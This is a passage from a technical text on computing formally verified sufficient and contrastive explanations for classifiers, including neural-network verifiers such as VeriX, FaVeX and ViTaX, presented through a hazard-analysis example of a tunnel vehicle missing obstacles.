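Shih and colleagues defined sufficient explanations in 2018, calling them "prime-implicant explanations". In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal combination of conditions that makes a formula true. Their method converts a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart with one feature test at each step, and then extracts the explanations from it. The conversion can take exponential time, and it has to finish before any explanation can be extracted.

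For the extraction, they adapted an algorithm from a 1993 paper on fault trees. Safety engineers had long searched fault trees for minimal cut sets, minimal combinations of component events that cause the accident. The set {glare, low contrast} plays the same role for the classifier's failure, so hazard analysts will find at least this part of the field familiar.

Later in 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues arrived at an equivalent definition by starting from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. They called the result an abductive explanation. Their method represents the classifier as a set of constraints instead of a diagram, and calls a solver each time the deletion algorithm frees a feature. It therefore works, at least in principle, for any classifier that can be expressed as constraints, including neural networks.

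Ignatiev and colleagues later defined contrastive explanations formally, in the 2020 paper that proved the duality. They based the definition on an observation from research into how people explain things: someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else.

### Which classifiers are easy to explain

The four-feature classifier belongs to the easiest family, linear classifiers, which add a weighted contribution from each feature. With all four features free, the best possible score is 5. Holding glare at its recorded value lowers this by 4, holding contrast or motion lowers it by 2 each, and holding size doesn't lower it at all. If the engineer holds the features with the largest effect first, glare brings the best score to 1 and contrast brings it to −1. This is below the threshold, so the explanation {glare, low contrast} is complete after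 two steps.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) proved that this procedure always finds a smallest sufficient explanation, in little more time than it takes to sort the features. The procedure also works for naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

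For other families, the computing time needed to find one minimal explanation varies widely. In the slides, Marques-Silva groups them roughly as follows, where "easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Type of classifier | In theory | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, naive Bayes, decision tree | Easy | Fast |
| Random forest, boosted trees, decision list | Hard | Usually fast |
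| Neural network | Hard | Feasible in some cases |
| General Bayesian network | Hard | Slow |

Decision trees belong in the first row because the deletion algorithm quickly removes unnecessary features from their paths. An engineer can't simply read the explanation off the tree. A tree for the tunnel classifier might test size first, then glare, then contrast. The rock's path would be "large, glare, low contrast", and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that its size mattered. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that with trees from modern learning programs, often more than 80% of the paths contain unnecessary features.

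Theoretical hardness concerns the worst case and doesn't always matter in practice. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are one example. Marques-Silva gives the example of the simplex algorithm for linear programs, which can take exponential time but hardly ever does.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that finding a smallest explanation is NP-complete for decision diagrams, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. For neural networks, just checking whether a given set forces the output is about as hard. Finding a smallest explanation for them is harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a program that could solve every NP-complete problem in one step.

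Searching for a smallest explanation instead of a minimal one often gains little. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues tested both searches on neural networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 units. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, a minimal explanation had 11.4 features on average and took 0.06 seconds to find, while a smallest one had 9.4 and took 2.9 seconds. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, a minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average, and they found no smallest explanation within an hour.

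The minimal explanations of the digits also contained 64% of the pixels on average, or about 500. An engineer can act on "glare and low contrast", but hardly on a list of 500 brightness values. In July 2026, Marques-Silva still saw no improvement on those first experiments for explanations over the whole feature space. Research on neural networks has turned to explanations that hold within a neighbourhood of one input.

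## Computing sufficient explanations for a neural network

Addition was enough to check whether freeing a feature could change the four-feature classifier's output, but for a neural network the deletion algorithm has to call a verifier for each check. Suppose the tunnel vehicle's network takes small greyscale images and labels a picture of a fallen rock "clear". To check whether it can free a particular pixel, the algorithm defines an input region in which this pixel and all pixels freed earlier may differ from their recorded values by up to ε, while every other pixel keeps its recorded value. The verifier then tries to prove that the score for "clear" stays above the score for "obstacle" throughout this region.

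If the verifier proves the statement, the pixel stays free. If it finds a counterexample (an image in the region that the network labels "obstacle"), the program holds the pixel at its recorded value and saves the image. If the verifier returns "unknown", the program must also hold the pixel, because only a proof justifies freeing it.

The pixels still held fixed at the end are a sufficient explanation of the miss. This explanation is guaranteed to be minimal only if the program found a counterexample for each of those pixels. An image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries, and if the network has ten classes, each query may involve nine comparisons. The result also depends on the verifier having no programming errors.

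### What a verifier calculates

A verifier can't try every image in the region, because there are infinitely many. Bound propagation instead passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Most networks in this field consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take two pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, and let ε be 0.1. A ReLU neuron receives p − q and outputs h = max(0, p − q). Suppose that "clear" beats "obstacle" by a margin of p − 2h. In the recorded image, h is 0.1 and the margin is 0.4. If both pixels may vary, the calculation runs as follows:

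1. p lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and q between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. p − q lies between 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.
3. h lies between 0 and 0.3.
4. The margin is at least 0.5 − 2 · 0.3 = −0.1.

The lower bound is negative, so the verifier has no proof. It has no counterexample either, because the bound combines p = 0.5 with h = 0.3, and h reaches 0.3 only when p is 0.7. A verifier that uses only these ranges must return "unknown".

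A complete verifier, which always reaches a definite answer given enough time, can split the neuron into two cases. If p is at least q, then h = p − q and the margin is 2q − p, which is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. If p is less than q, then h = 0 and the margin is p, which is at least 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network's output can't change.

Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 20 neurons can produce more than a million. Modern verifiers calculate bounds first and split only neurons whose input could be either positive or negative. This saves a lot of work, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. Engineers therefore set a time limit, and even a complete verifier returns "unknown" if it reaches that limit.

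Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly bound each neuron with linear formulas in the pixel values instead of fixed ranges. In the example, the neuron's output never exceeds 0.75 · (p − q + 0.1), the straight line between its values at −0.1 and 0.3. The margin is therefore at least 1.5q − 0.5p − 0.15, whose lowest value is 0.6 − 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.1. This proves the statement without splitting. In a deep network, however, the gaps between such lines and the neurons' actual outputs accumulate, and the method often returns "unknown" too.

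An incomplete verifier makes explanations larger but not wrong. With ranges alone, the program could free q first, because the margin would be at least 0.6 − 2 · 0.2 = 0.2. It would then get "unknown" for p and hold p fixed. The explanation would be {p}, although both pixels can vary without changing the output.

### VeriX

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied this method to image networks in *VERIX*. Their program, VeriX, runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou, a complete verifier. VeriX explains whatever class the network outputs, correct or not, so an engineer can use it to explain a dangerous error.

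To choose the order, VeriX changes each pixel by itself, setting it to zero or inverting it, and records how much the network's confidence falls. It then tries to free the least influential pixels first. This ranking is a simple saliency map, but a poor ranking can only make the explanation larger, because the verifier still checks every step.

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST handwritten digits (784 pixels) and GTSRB German traffic signs (1,024 pixels). The perturbation radius was 5% of the brightness range for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. They compared VeriX with LIME and with Anchors, which divides an image into segments and uses sampling to pick those that almost suffice to determine the output.

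| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| VeriX, incomplete verifier | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

VeriX gave the smallest explanations but took much longer than the heuristic methods. Using the incomplete verifier nearly doubled the size of the digit explanations. It had little effect on the size of the sign explanations, probably because ε was so small that simple bounds were usually enough for verification.

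To test Anchors, Wu and colleagues kept the selected segments of an image and replaced the rest with parts of other images. After 1,000 such replacements, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations had preserved the output every time. They list VeriX at 100%, but the figures are not comparable, because VeriX guarantees the output only against changes of up to ε, and a new background is a far larger change. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) made a better comparison by measuring how often the heuristic explanations met the formal definition of sufficiency. Explanations from Anchors met it for 25% of digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

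VeriX's explanations often contain pixels that a person would ignore. For a handwritten "2", they include parts of the black background as well as the white stroke. White pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3", so the network's prediction depends on those parts being black. An explanation of the missed rock might likewise include an empty stretch of track, and the engineer shouldn't dismiss such pixels as noise.

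These results came from tiny networks. The digit network had 20 ReLU neurons and 92% accuracy, well below what is easily achievable on these images. The sign network also had 20 and distinguished only ten kinds of sign.

### VeriX on an aircraft taxiing network

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that helps an aircraft stay on the taxiway. Software crops the picture from a camera on the right wing and reduces it to 27 by 54 grey pixels. The network has 30 ReLU neurons and uses these 1,458 values to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. Because the output is a number instead of a class, the verifier has to prove that the estimate can't change by more than a set tolerance.

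With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly followed the centreline and a more distant line on the taxiway. In some images, they also included an area at the bottom centre that contained no line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network needs to check whether the centreline is present there. An engineer could use the explanations to predict where dirt on the lens or a patch of fresh tarmac would be most likely to disturb the estimate.

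The proofs apply only while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values. A change in brightness due to the weather alters those pixels too, so the proofs don't support Wu and colleagues' suggestion that modest disturbances of this kind will not compromise taxiing. To cover a change in brightness, the engineer would have to verify a region in which every pixel changes together, like the haze regions in DeepCert.

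The six estimates shown also had errors of at most 20 centimetres, whereas the network's average error on the test images was 82 centimetres. For a hazard analysis, the images with the largest errors would have been more informative.

### Fewer and easier queries

Later programs keep the deletion algorithm's goal but reduce the number of queries or make each one easier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced VeriX+, which makes three main changes:

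- **Order.** VeriX+ lets each pixel vary by ε on its own and calculates a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It then tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. VeriX's ranking ignored ε.
- **Batches.** VeriX+ tries to free half of the pixels in a single query. If the proof fails, it halves the batch and tries again.
- **Classes.** In each query, VeriX+ compares the predicted class with the runner-up first, because a counterexample is most likely there and makes the remaining comparisons unnecessary.

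On a convolutional network for digits, the average time fell from 439 to 42 seconds, while the explanations shrank only from 106 to 101 pixels. On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the time fell from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanations shrank from 569 to 356 pixels. These networks again had only 20 ReLU neurons each. Batches save time only when many consecutive pixels in the order are irrelevant. If most pixels belong to the explanation, most batches fail and the program makes more queries than if it had tested one pixel at a time.

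Bassan and colleagues made the network smaller by merging neurons that behave alike within the input region. Their method adds an error margin, so the merged network outputs a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain the original score. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. The converse doesn't hold, so when a proof fails, the program tries the merged network's counterexample on the original. If the original network's output also changes, the pixel being tested belongs in the explanation. If not, the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the query.

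They illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and three hidden neurons. With all three neurons merged and only the third input held fixed, the score of the predicted class lies between 17 and 59 and that of the other class between 4 and 28. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive. With only two neurons merged, the ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22 and no longer overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient. The program reached this answer without analysing the full network.

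Compared with the same algorithm on the original network, this took 41% less time for digits, 36% less for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 56% less for traffic signs. An explanation of a traffic sign still took almost three hours on average. The method is most useful when time is short. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the average explanation had 204 pixels instead of 409, because the program had freed more pixels by then.

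*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from Airbus, introduces a way to free many pixels together without choosing an order first. Pixels that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. Suppose "clear" leads by a margin of 1.0, and freeing each of three pixels can reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Freeing all three could reduce the margin by 1.2 and change the output. FAME calculates these worst-case reductions for all pixels from one set of linear bounds, then frees as many pixels as it can while keeping their total reduction below the margin, in this case the first two.

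The bounds are loose if every pixel may vary, so FAME first assumes that only a limited number of pixels change at once. After freeing a batch, it recalculates the bounds for the smaller problem and looks for another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually. The resulting explanation is minimal as far as these bounds can establish. An engineer can then use VeriX+ with a complete verifier to remove any unnecessary pixels that remain.

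For a convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME produced explanations of 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds to produce explanations of 338 pixels. FAME's explanations were also smaller on both digit networks, but larger on the other traffic-sign network, at 333 pixels against 313. The gain in speed is more certain than the gain in size, because VeriX+'s explanations for one of the digit networks had 280 pixels in these tests, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported 180 for a digit network of the same type at the same ε.

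### Pixels that the verifier can't decide

On larger networks, time limits become the main problem. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tested CNN-7, a network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons. They first ran the standard method on three digit images with a limit of 60 seconds per query. It took four hours per image and included 452 of the 784 pixels in the explanation. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of these 452 pixels, and each was included because the verifier ran out of time.

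Their own program, FaVeX, sorts the pixels into three groups:

- **Proved irrelevant.** All these pixels can vary together by up to ε without changing the output, provided all the others keep their values.
- **With a counterexample.** The verifier found an image with a different output when it added this pixel to those already free.
- **Undecided.** The verifier reached its time limit.

The standard method fixes an undecided pixel at its recorded value in all later queries. FaVeX can let the pixel vary instead, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. FaVeX also starts each search from the image that came closest to changing the output in the previous query, and at first varies only the new pixel.

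FaVeX took an average of 74 minutes for each of the same three digit images. It found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. On three CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels, the average time fell from seven hours to 109 minutes, and FaVeX found counterexamples for 467 pixels and left 266 undecided. On small networks with 20 or 100 ReLU neurons, it was up to 16 times faster than the batch search used in VeriX+.

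An analyst should report the undecided pixels separately, because merging them with either other group would mislead readers. Suppose the digit result were an explanation of the missed rock. The proof that the network must output "clear" depends on holding fixed all 456 pixels in the second and third groups. If the analyst reported only the 207 with counterexamples, the claim that they force the output would be unproven. If the analyst reported all 456 as pixels that matter, some of the 249 undecided ones might turn out to be irrelevant. A faster computer or a longer time limit could shrink the undecided group without any change to the network.

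The counterexample group also needs careful wording. De Palma and colleagues illustrate this with a small tumour classifier with nine features. In the standard run, the verifier ran out of time on feature 7, so the program held it, and the verifier later proved feature 8 irrelevant. FaVeX left feature 7 free and then found a counterexample for feature 8. An engineer can confirm this counterexample by running the network once, but it may depend on changing feature 7 as well, so it doesn't prove that feature 8 would be necessary if the undecided features were held. The report should therefore include the saved image along with the pixel's position.

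### When the explanation covers most of the image

An explanation that contains most of the pixels is of little use to an engineer, and such explanations are more likely for the images that matter in a hazard analysis. In a test of VeriX+ on digits, Wu and colleagues found that explanations had 177 pixels on average when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. A plausible reason is that wrong outputs often have narrow margins, so small changes in many different places can overturn them.

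The size of an explanation can indicate that the network's output is wrong. Wu and colleagues used it together with the network's confidence to separate correct from incorrect outputs, with an accuracy of 82% on digits and 73% on traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The calculation is too slow to run in a moving vehicle, but it could help an engineer decide which recorded images to inspect first.

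The size of an explanation depends heavily on ε. For one handwritten "0", VeriX's explanation contained no pixels when ε was 1%, because no change of that size could alter the output. At 5% it contained part of the digit's outline, and it grew further at 10% and 100%. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is still irrelevant, which shows how the choice of ε affects the explanation. A set of pixels sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, but not necessarily for a larger one, so reducing ε until the explanation looks neat weakens the guarantee. It is better to take ε from the hazard analysis, for instance from measured camera noise, and to fix it before the first run.

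The order in which pixels are tested can matter just as much. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU neurons, De Palma and colleagues obtained explanations of 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 352 with their own, at the same ε. Their order is similar to VeriX+'s but ranks pixels by the margin between the predicted class and its closest competitor. No order was best throughout. On digits, their ranking gave smaller explanations with simpler bounds than with tighter ones.

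If an explanation is too large, the engineer should first check how many of its pixels are undecided. If many are, a longer time limit or a better verifier may shrink the explanation. If nearly all have counterexamples, it is worth testing the pixels in a different order. The engineer can also divide the image into blocks and free or hold each block as a unit. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a digit image has 49 features instead of 784. The explanation may then contain more pixels than necessary, but it is easier to read and takes far fewer queries.

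Training the network differently may also help. Wu and colleagues trained a second digit network on images that an attack program had altered. Its explanations of correct outputs averaged 128 pixels instead of 177, and 52% of the correctly classified images needed no explanation, compared with 4% for the original network. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point. Such training is a possible repair, but it doesn't explain the original network's failures.

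If the explanation stays large whatever the engineer does, the error probably isn't tied to any small part of the image, and a contrastive explanation may be easier to use.

### How large the networks can be

CNN-7 is the largest network in these experiments, with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17 million weights. Its explanations took more than an hour per image, covered well over half of each image and left hundreds of pixels undecided. An ordinary network with as many neurons would probably be harder to explain, because the developers had trained CNN-7 specifically to be robust and easy to verify.

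Other results for large networks have similar limits. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with an incomplete verifier on a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons. This took almost two and a half hours per image, and the explanations were not guaranteed to be minimal. Boumazouza and colleagues used FAME to explain the outputs of a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers, but they note that their bounds become looser as networks get deeper. De Palma and colleagues put the previous limit for provably minimal explanations at 20 to 60 ReLU neurons.

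The images were also very small. A one-megapixel camera image has almost a thousand times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the deletion algorithm may need a separate query for each pixel. Engineers can't yet run these programs on the full camera network of a road vehicle, but they can use them on small networks, such as one that classifies a downscaled image or makes a decision from a few measurements.

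### Choosing a model that is easier to explain

For such a task, the engineer may be able to choose a model whose explanations are easier to compute. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small network and the output score is the sum of the networks' outputs, so a feature's contribution never depends on the values of the other features. The verifier can therefore examine each network separately, and tight bounds are much easier to find because each network has only one input.

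Suppose an additive version of the tunnel classifier outputs "clear" for the rock with a margin of 1.2. Within the input region, changing glare can reduce this margin by at most 0.9, contrast by 0.6, motion by 0.4 and size by 0.1. Together they can reduce it by 2.0, which is enough to change the output. If the engineer holds glare fixed, the other three can reduce the margin by at most 1.1, so the output stays "clear" and glare alone is a sufficient explanation.

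With two classes, holding the features with the largest reductions first always gives a smallest explanation, as it did for the linear classifier. The deletion algorithm does not guarantee this. If it tried to free glare first, it would end with {contrast, motion}, which is minimal but has two features. Computing an explanation for the additive model requires one set of bounds per feature and some sorting, instead of a series of queries about the whole network.

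An additive model can't learn interactions between features, such as glare mattering only when contrast is low. It is also a poor choice for raw images, where a single pixel means little without its neighbours. It is better suited to a later stage of the system that works with a few measured quantities, such as distance, speed or signal strength.

The vehicle must also use the additive model itself. If the engineer keeps the original network and trains an additive model to imitate it, the proofs apply only to the imitation, as with the wildfire detector's blur function. Boumazouza and colleagues object to substitute models in general for this reason.

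## Finding the changes that lead to a dangerous error

The explanations so far concerned errors that a classifier had already made, but a hazard analysis should also find errors before they happen. The engineer can start from an image that the classifier labels correctly and ask which changes would produce the error rated worst. For the tunnel vehicle, that error is labelling an obstacle "clear".

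The four-feature classifier gives a large, still rock that contrasts well with the track bed, without glare, a score of 2 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 3, so it correctly outputs "obstacle". Glare alone would lower the score to −1, and the vehicle would miss the rock. Low contrast alone would lower the score only to 1, and small size alone only to 2, but together they would lower it to 0, and the vehicle would again miss the rock. The correct output therefore has two contrastive explanations, {glare} and {contrast, size}, each a set of features whose change can cause the dangerous error.

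### Contrastive explanations and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that lies within a set distance ε of a recorded input but gets a different class. Attackers can produce such inputs, but so can dirt or sensor noise. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* that the features an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation. Conversely, every contrastive explanation within distance ε has an adversarial example that changes only the features in the explanation. An engineer can therefore find contrastive explanations with any verifier that searches for adversarial examples, as long as it allows some features to be held fixed.

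An adversarial example is usually less informative than a contrastive explanation. A verifier may return an image in which all 784 pixels differ slightly from the original, although changing 60 of them would have been enough to cause the error. If those 60 form a patch, the engineer knows where dirt on the lens could do harm. Adversarial examples and contrastive explanations match most closely when distance is the number of changed features. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a contrastive explanation with k features then corresponds to an adversarial example that changes k features.

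*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves that the duality between sufficient and contrastive explanations also holds within a neighbourhood of one input. If the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, there is no contrastive explanation, and the only sufficient explanation is the empty set.

### Searching when there are many pixels

The deletion algorithm run in reverse needs one query per pixel to find a contrastive explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva use binary search instead. For example, an image might have eight pixels and an output that can change if all eight vary. The program frees only the first four, and the verifier proves that the output can't change. The output can change with the first six free but not with the first five, so pixel 6 belongs in the explanation, and pixels 7 and 8 can keep their recorded values. The program leaves pixel 6 free and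 repeats the search among the first five.

Each round adds one pixel to the explanation and takes about log₂ n queries for n pixels. An explanation with 10 of 784 pixels would need roughly 100 queries, compared with 784 for trying every pixel once. But halving is slower when explanations are large. On a fully connected digit network, where explanations averaged 186 pixels, it took 1,235 queries per image.

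Izza and Marques-Silva wrote SwiftCXp, a program that runs 30 queries in parallel, testing several cut-off points at once. Towards the end, it takes a batch of the remaining pixels and checks whether holding each one fixed would stop the output from changing. If so for every pixel, it adds the whole batch to the explanation. At the start, SwiftCXp also discards any pixel that the first adversarial example left unchanged, which left between 49% and 72% of the pixels to search on digits, but 99% on traffic signs.

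| Network | ε | Pixels in explanation | SwiftCXp | Halving without parallel queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, fully connected | 0.15 | 216 | 68 s | No result within 4 hours |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.008 | 130 | 18 s | No result within 4 hours |
| Digits, fully connected | 0.08 | 186 | 588 s | 611 s, but 20% of runs timed out |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.15 | 572 | 933 s | No result within 4 hours |

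The gain is large in three of the four rows, but on the fully connected digit network, 30 processes hardly saved any time on the runs that finished. A contrastive explanation can be as unwieldy as a sufficient one, since the 572 pixels in the last row are almost three-quarters of the image.

To list many explanations, Izza and Marques-Silva combine the verifier with a logical solver that tracks which combinations of pixels are already settled. The solver proposes a set of pixels to free. If freeing them can change the output, the program shrinks this set to a contrastive explanation. If not, the pixels still held fixed contain a sufficient explanation, and the program shrinks that set instead. The solver then rules out every combination that the new explanation settles and proposes another. When no combinations are left, the program has listed every contrastive and sufficient explanation.

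For images, the complete lists would be far too long, so the search stopped at 100 contrastive explanations per image. This took about four minutes for a traffic sign and two hours for a digit. For one speed-limit sign, the explanations averaged 59 pixels each but together used only 160 different pixels. An engineer testing the camera could start by putting dirt on that part of the image. However, a partial list can't be used to determine which pixels are enough to protect the output, because a set that shares a pixel with each of the 100 explanations may share none with one that isn't on the list.

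### Asking about one class

A stop sign can be mistaken for dozens of other signs, and a search that accepts any wrong class will often return a harmless one, so the engineer has to specify the dangerous class. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) does this by merging all the other classes into one. To find what would change a diagnosis from disease type 2 to type 0, it searches for minimal changes that move the patient out of the merged class "not type 0".

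Verification research had already adopted the idea. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced "targeted robustness", which holds for a region if the network gives no input in that region a specified wrong label. In the paper's example, a car's network must never classify a green traffic light as red, but classifying it as yellow may be tolerable.

A contrastive explanation guarantees only one failing input, even when it concerns the right class. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends it to a region of inputs by finding which of the unchanged features have to stay as they are. For the high-contrast rock, the change is glare, and the only feature that has to stay the same is that the rock is still. A still object in glare scores at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the classifier misses it whatever its contrast and size. This gives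 the engineer four failing inputs instead of one, and the condition "still object in glare" can go directly into the hazard analysis.

The program first finds a contrastive explanation together with an input that fails, then runs the deletion algorithm on that input while holding the changed features fixed. In tests on small neural networks for tabular data, this took 0.3 seconds on average and changed about two features. The program also had to hold about 21 other features fixed, in datasets that averaged 27 features, so the guaranteed regions were often narrow. The tests did not include images, and any wrong class counted as a failure.

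### ViTaX and the stop sign

In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) present ViTaX, a program for image networks. Their main example is a network that correctly recognises a stop sign. The smallest change that causes an error makes the network output "no passing", which they consider a low risk. It takes a larger change to reach "60 kph", but a car that read the sign this way might drive into the junction without stopping. VeriX looks for pixels that protect the output against every other class, so its result is limited by "no passing". ViTaX checks only against the class that the engineer specifies.

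Let y be the correct class, t the dangerous class and A a set of pixels. The pixels in A may each change by up to ε, while all others keep their recorded values. The network is targeted ε-robust for A if

l(y) > u(t)

where l(y) is the lowest score that y can get under these changes and u(t) is the highest score that t can get. If the verifier proves this inequality for the stop sign, no change of up to ε to the pixels in A can make the network prefer "60 kph" to "stop".

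ViTaX first ranks the pixels by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the score for "60 kph". It then looks for the longest sequence from the top of the ranking for which the verifier can prove the inequality. Wang and colleagues illustrate the search with 16 features:

1. All 16 may change: no proof.
2. The first 8 may change: no proof.
3. The first 4 may change: proof.
4. The first 6 may change: no proof.
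5. The first 5 may change: proof.

ViTaX returns the first five features. Halving is valid for the same reason the deletion algorithm is, because freeing more pixels can only add ways for the output to change. A proof that holds with eight pixels free therefore also holds with only the first four free, and a misreading found with four also exists with eight. DeepCert's halving search for haze levels did not have this guarantee. ViTaX needs about 10 queries for a digit image, whereas VeriX needs 784. As with VeriX, a poor ranking doesn't weaken the proof.

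Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on 100 images of digits and 100 of traffic signs, all correctly classified. They measured "fidelity", which is high if the worst change to the selected features greatly raises the dangerous class's score without raising another class's score above it.

| Method | Digits: fidelity | Digits: features | Digits: seconds | Signs: fidelity | Signs: features | Signs: seconds |
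|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 0.56 | 121 | 12 | 0.78 | 31 | 47 |
| VeriX | 0.16 | 472 | 700 | 0.10 | 765 | 1,536 |
| Anchors (adapted) | 0.11 | 42 | 4 | 0.57 | 75 | 9 |
| LIME (adapted) | 0.09 | 44 | 3 | 0.32 | 47 | 5 |

ViTaX is faster than VeriX because it makes fewer queries. Its fidelity scores are less impressive than they look, because it selects features for their effect on the dangerous class, which is what fidelity measures, while VeriX has no information about that class. The feature counts aren't comparable, because VeriX returns the features that must stay fixed and ViTaX returns features that may change.

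A further test replaced everything except the selected features with parts of images from the dangerous class. With ViTaX's selection, the network avoided the dangerous class in 97% of trials on digits but only 70% on signs. VeriX's much larger selections reached 99% and 93%.

The selected pixels are often plausible. For a "straight ahead" sign that the network might mistake for a turn, ViTaX selected the side of the arrow's shaft where the other arrowhead would be. Wang and colleagues give example images but no measurements for the taxiing network that VeriX had also explained. In these images, the selected pixels lay near the white lines close to the centre for small shifts in the output, and further ahead for larger ones.

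### Reading a ViTaX result

ViTaX returns a set of pixels that can change by up to ε without making the network prefer the dangerous class. It doesn't return a failing input. An engineer who read the highlighted pixels as the cause of a possible failure would take the guarantee to mean the opposite of what it does.

The next pixel in the ranking does not necessarily cause a failure. In the 16-feature example, the proof failed with six features. Changing those six may make the network misread the sign in some real image, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose to decide. ViTaX treats an "unknown" result from the verifier as not robust.

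The inequality itself can also be too strict. Suppose the same pixel v, which varies between 0 and 1, affects both scores:

- "stop" = 3 + 3v, which ranges from 3 to 6
- "60 kph" = 2 + 2v, which ranges from 2 to 4

The lowest score for "stop" is below the highest score for "60 kph", so the condition l(y) > u(t) fails. But the score for "stop" always exceeds the score for "60 kph" by 1 + v, which is at least 1 for every value of v. The network therefore never misreads the sign, but even exact ranges for the two scores are not enough to show this.

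This makes the size of the set hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues count small sets as better because they are more focused, but they also explain that a small set means the network is fragile at that image. A set may also be small because the verifier's bounds are loose, and their comparison of verifiers supports this. On one small digit network, the exact method returned 130 pixels on average and a faster approximate method returned 111, although the network was no more fragile and the explanation no more precise.

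Set sizes are more informative when the engineer compares several dangerous classes using the same network, verifier and ε. For images of a "4", ViTaX could free 9.6% of the pixels before the proof against "9" failed, and between 14.9% and 17.7% when the proof was against any other digit. People also confuse 4 and 9, so the difference probably reflects the network's behaviour.

The guarantee also covers only the class specified. In one test, a set of pixels was robust against turning a "7" into a "9", but the proof did not rule out an "8". For the stop sign, the engineer would have to repeat the search for 80 kph, 100 kph and every other sign that means "keep going".

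For larger networks, with up to about 694,000 weights, Wang and colleagues switched to the verifier CP-Star. ViTaX then took about a minute per digit image, but the result was no longer a proof about every image in the region. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which draws random images from the region, measures how far the network's scores deviate and sets a bound that most of these deviations fall within. With 999 samples and an allowed miss rate of 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest deviation. A new image drawn in the same way stays within the bound with at least 99% probability. A rare pattern of changes that leads to "60 kph" could still fall outside it, so the hazard analysis should record such a result as statistical evidence.

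ViTaX is therefore most useful as a quick first pass. When the proof fails, the engineer can run a complete verifier on the same pixels to search for an image in which "60 kph" scores at least as high as "stop". If the verifier finds one, the program can shrink the set of changed pixels to a contrastive explanation. If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether such an image exists.

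### A classifier for objects on the runway

Pixel-by-pixel searches treat every combination of small changes alike, but hazard analysts usually think in terms of conditions such as poor light. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined a prototype that Airbus was developing to help pilots notice objects while taxiing. The prototype sorts greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" and "negative" (no object). Its network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly. They started from those 1,145 images and used Marabou as the verifier.

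They considered three kinds of change, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Noise:** every pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- **Brightness:** the same number b, between −β and β, is added to every pixel.
- **Contrast:** every pixel's distance from a fixed grey value is multiplied by the same number c, between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

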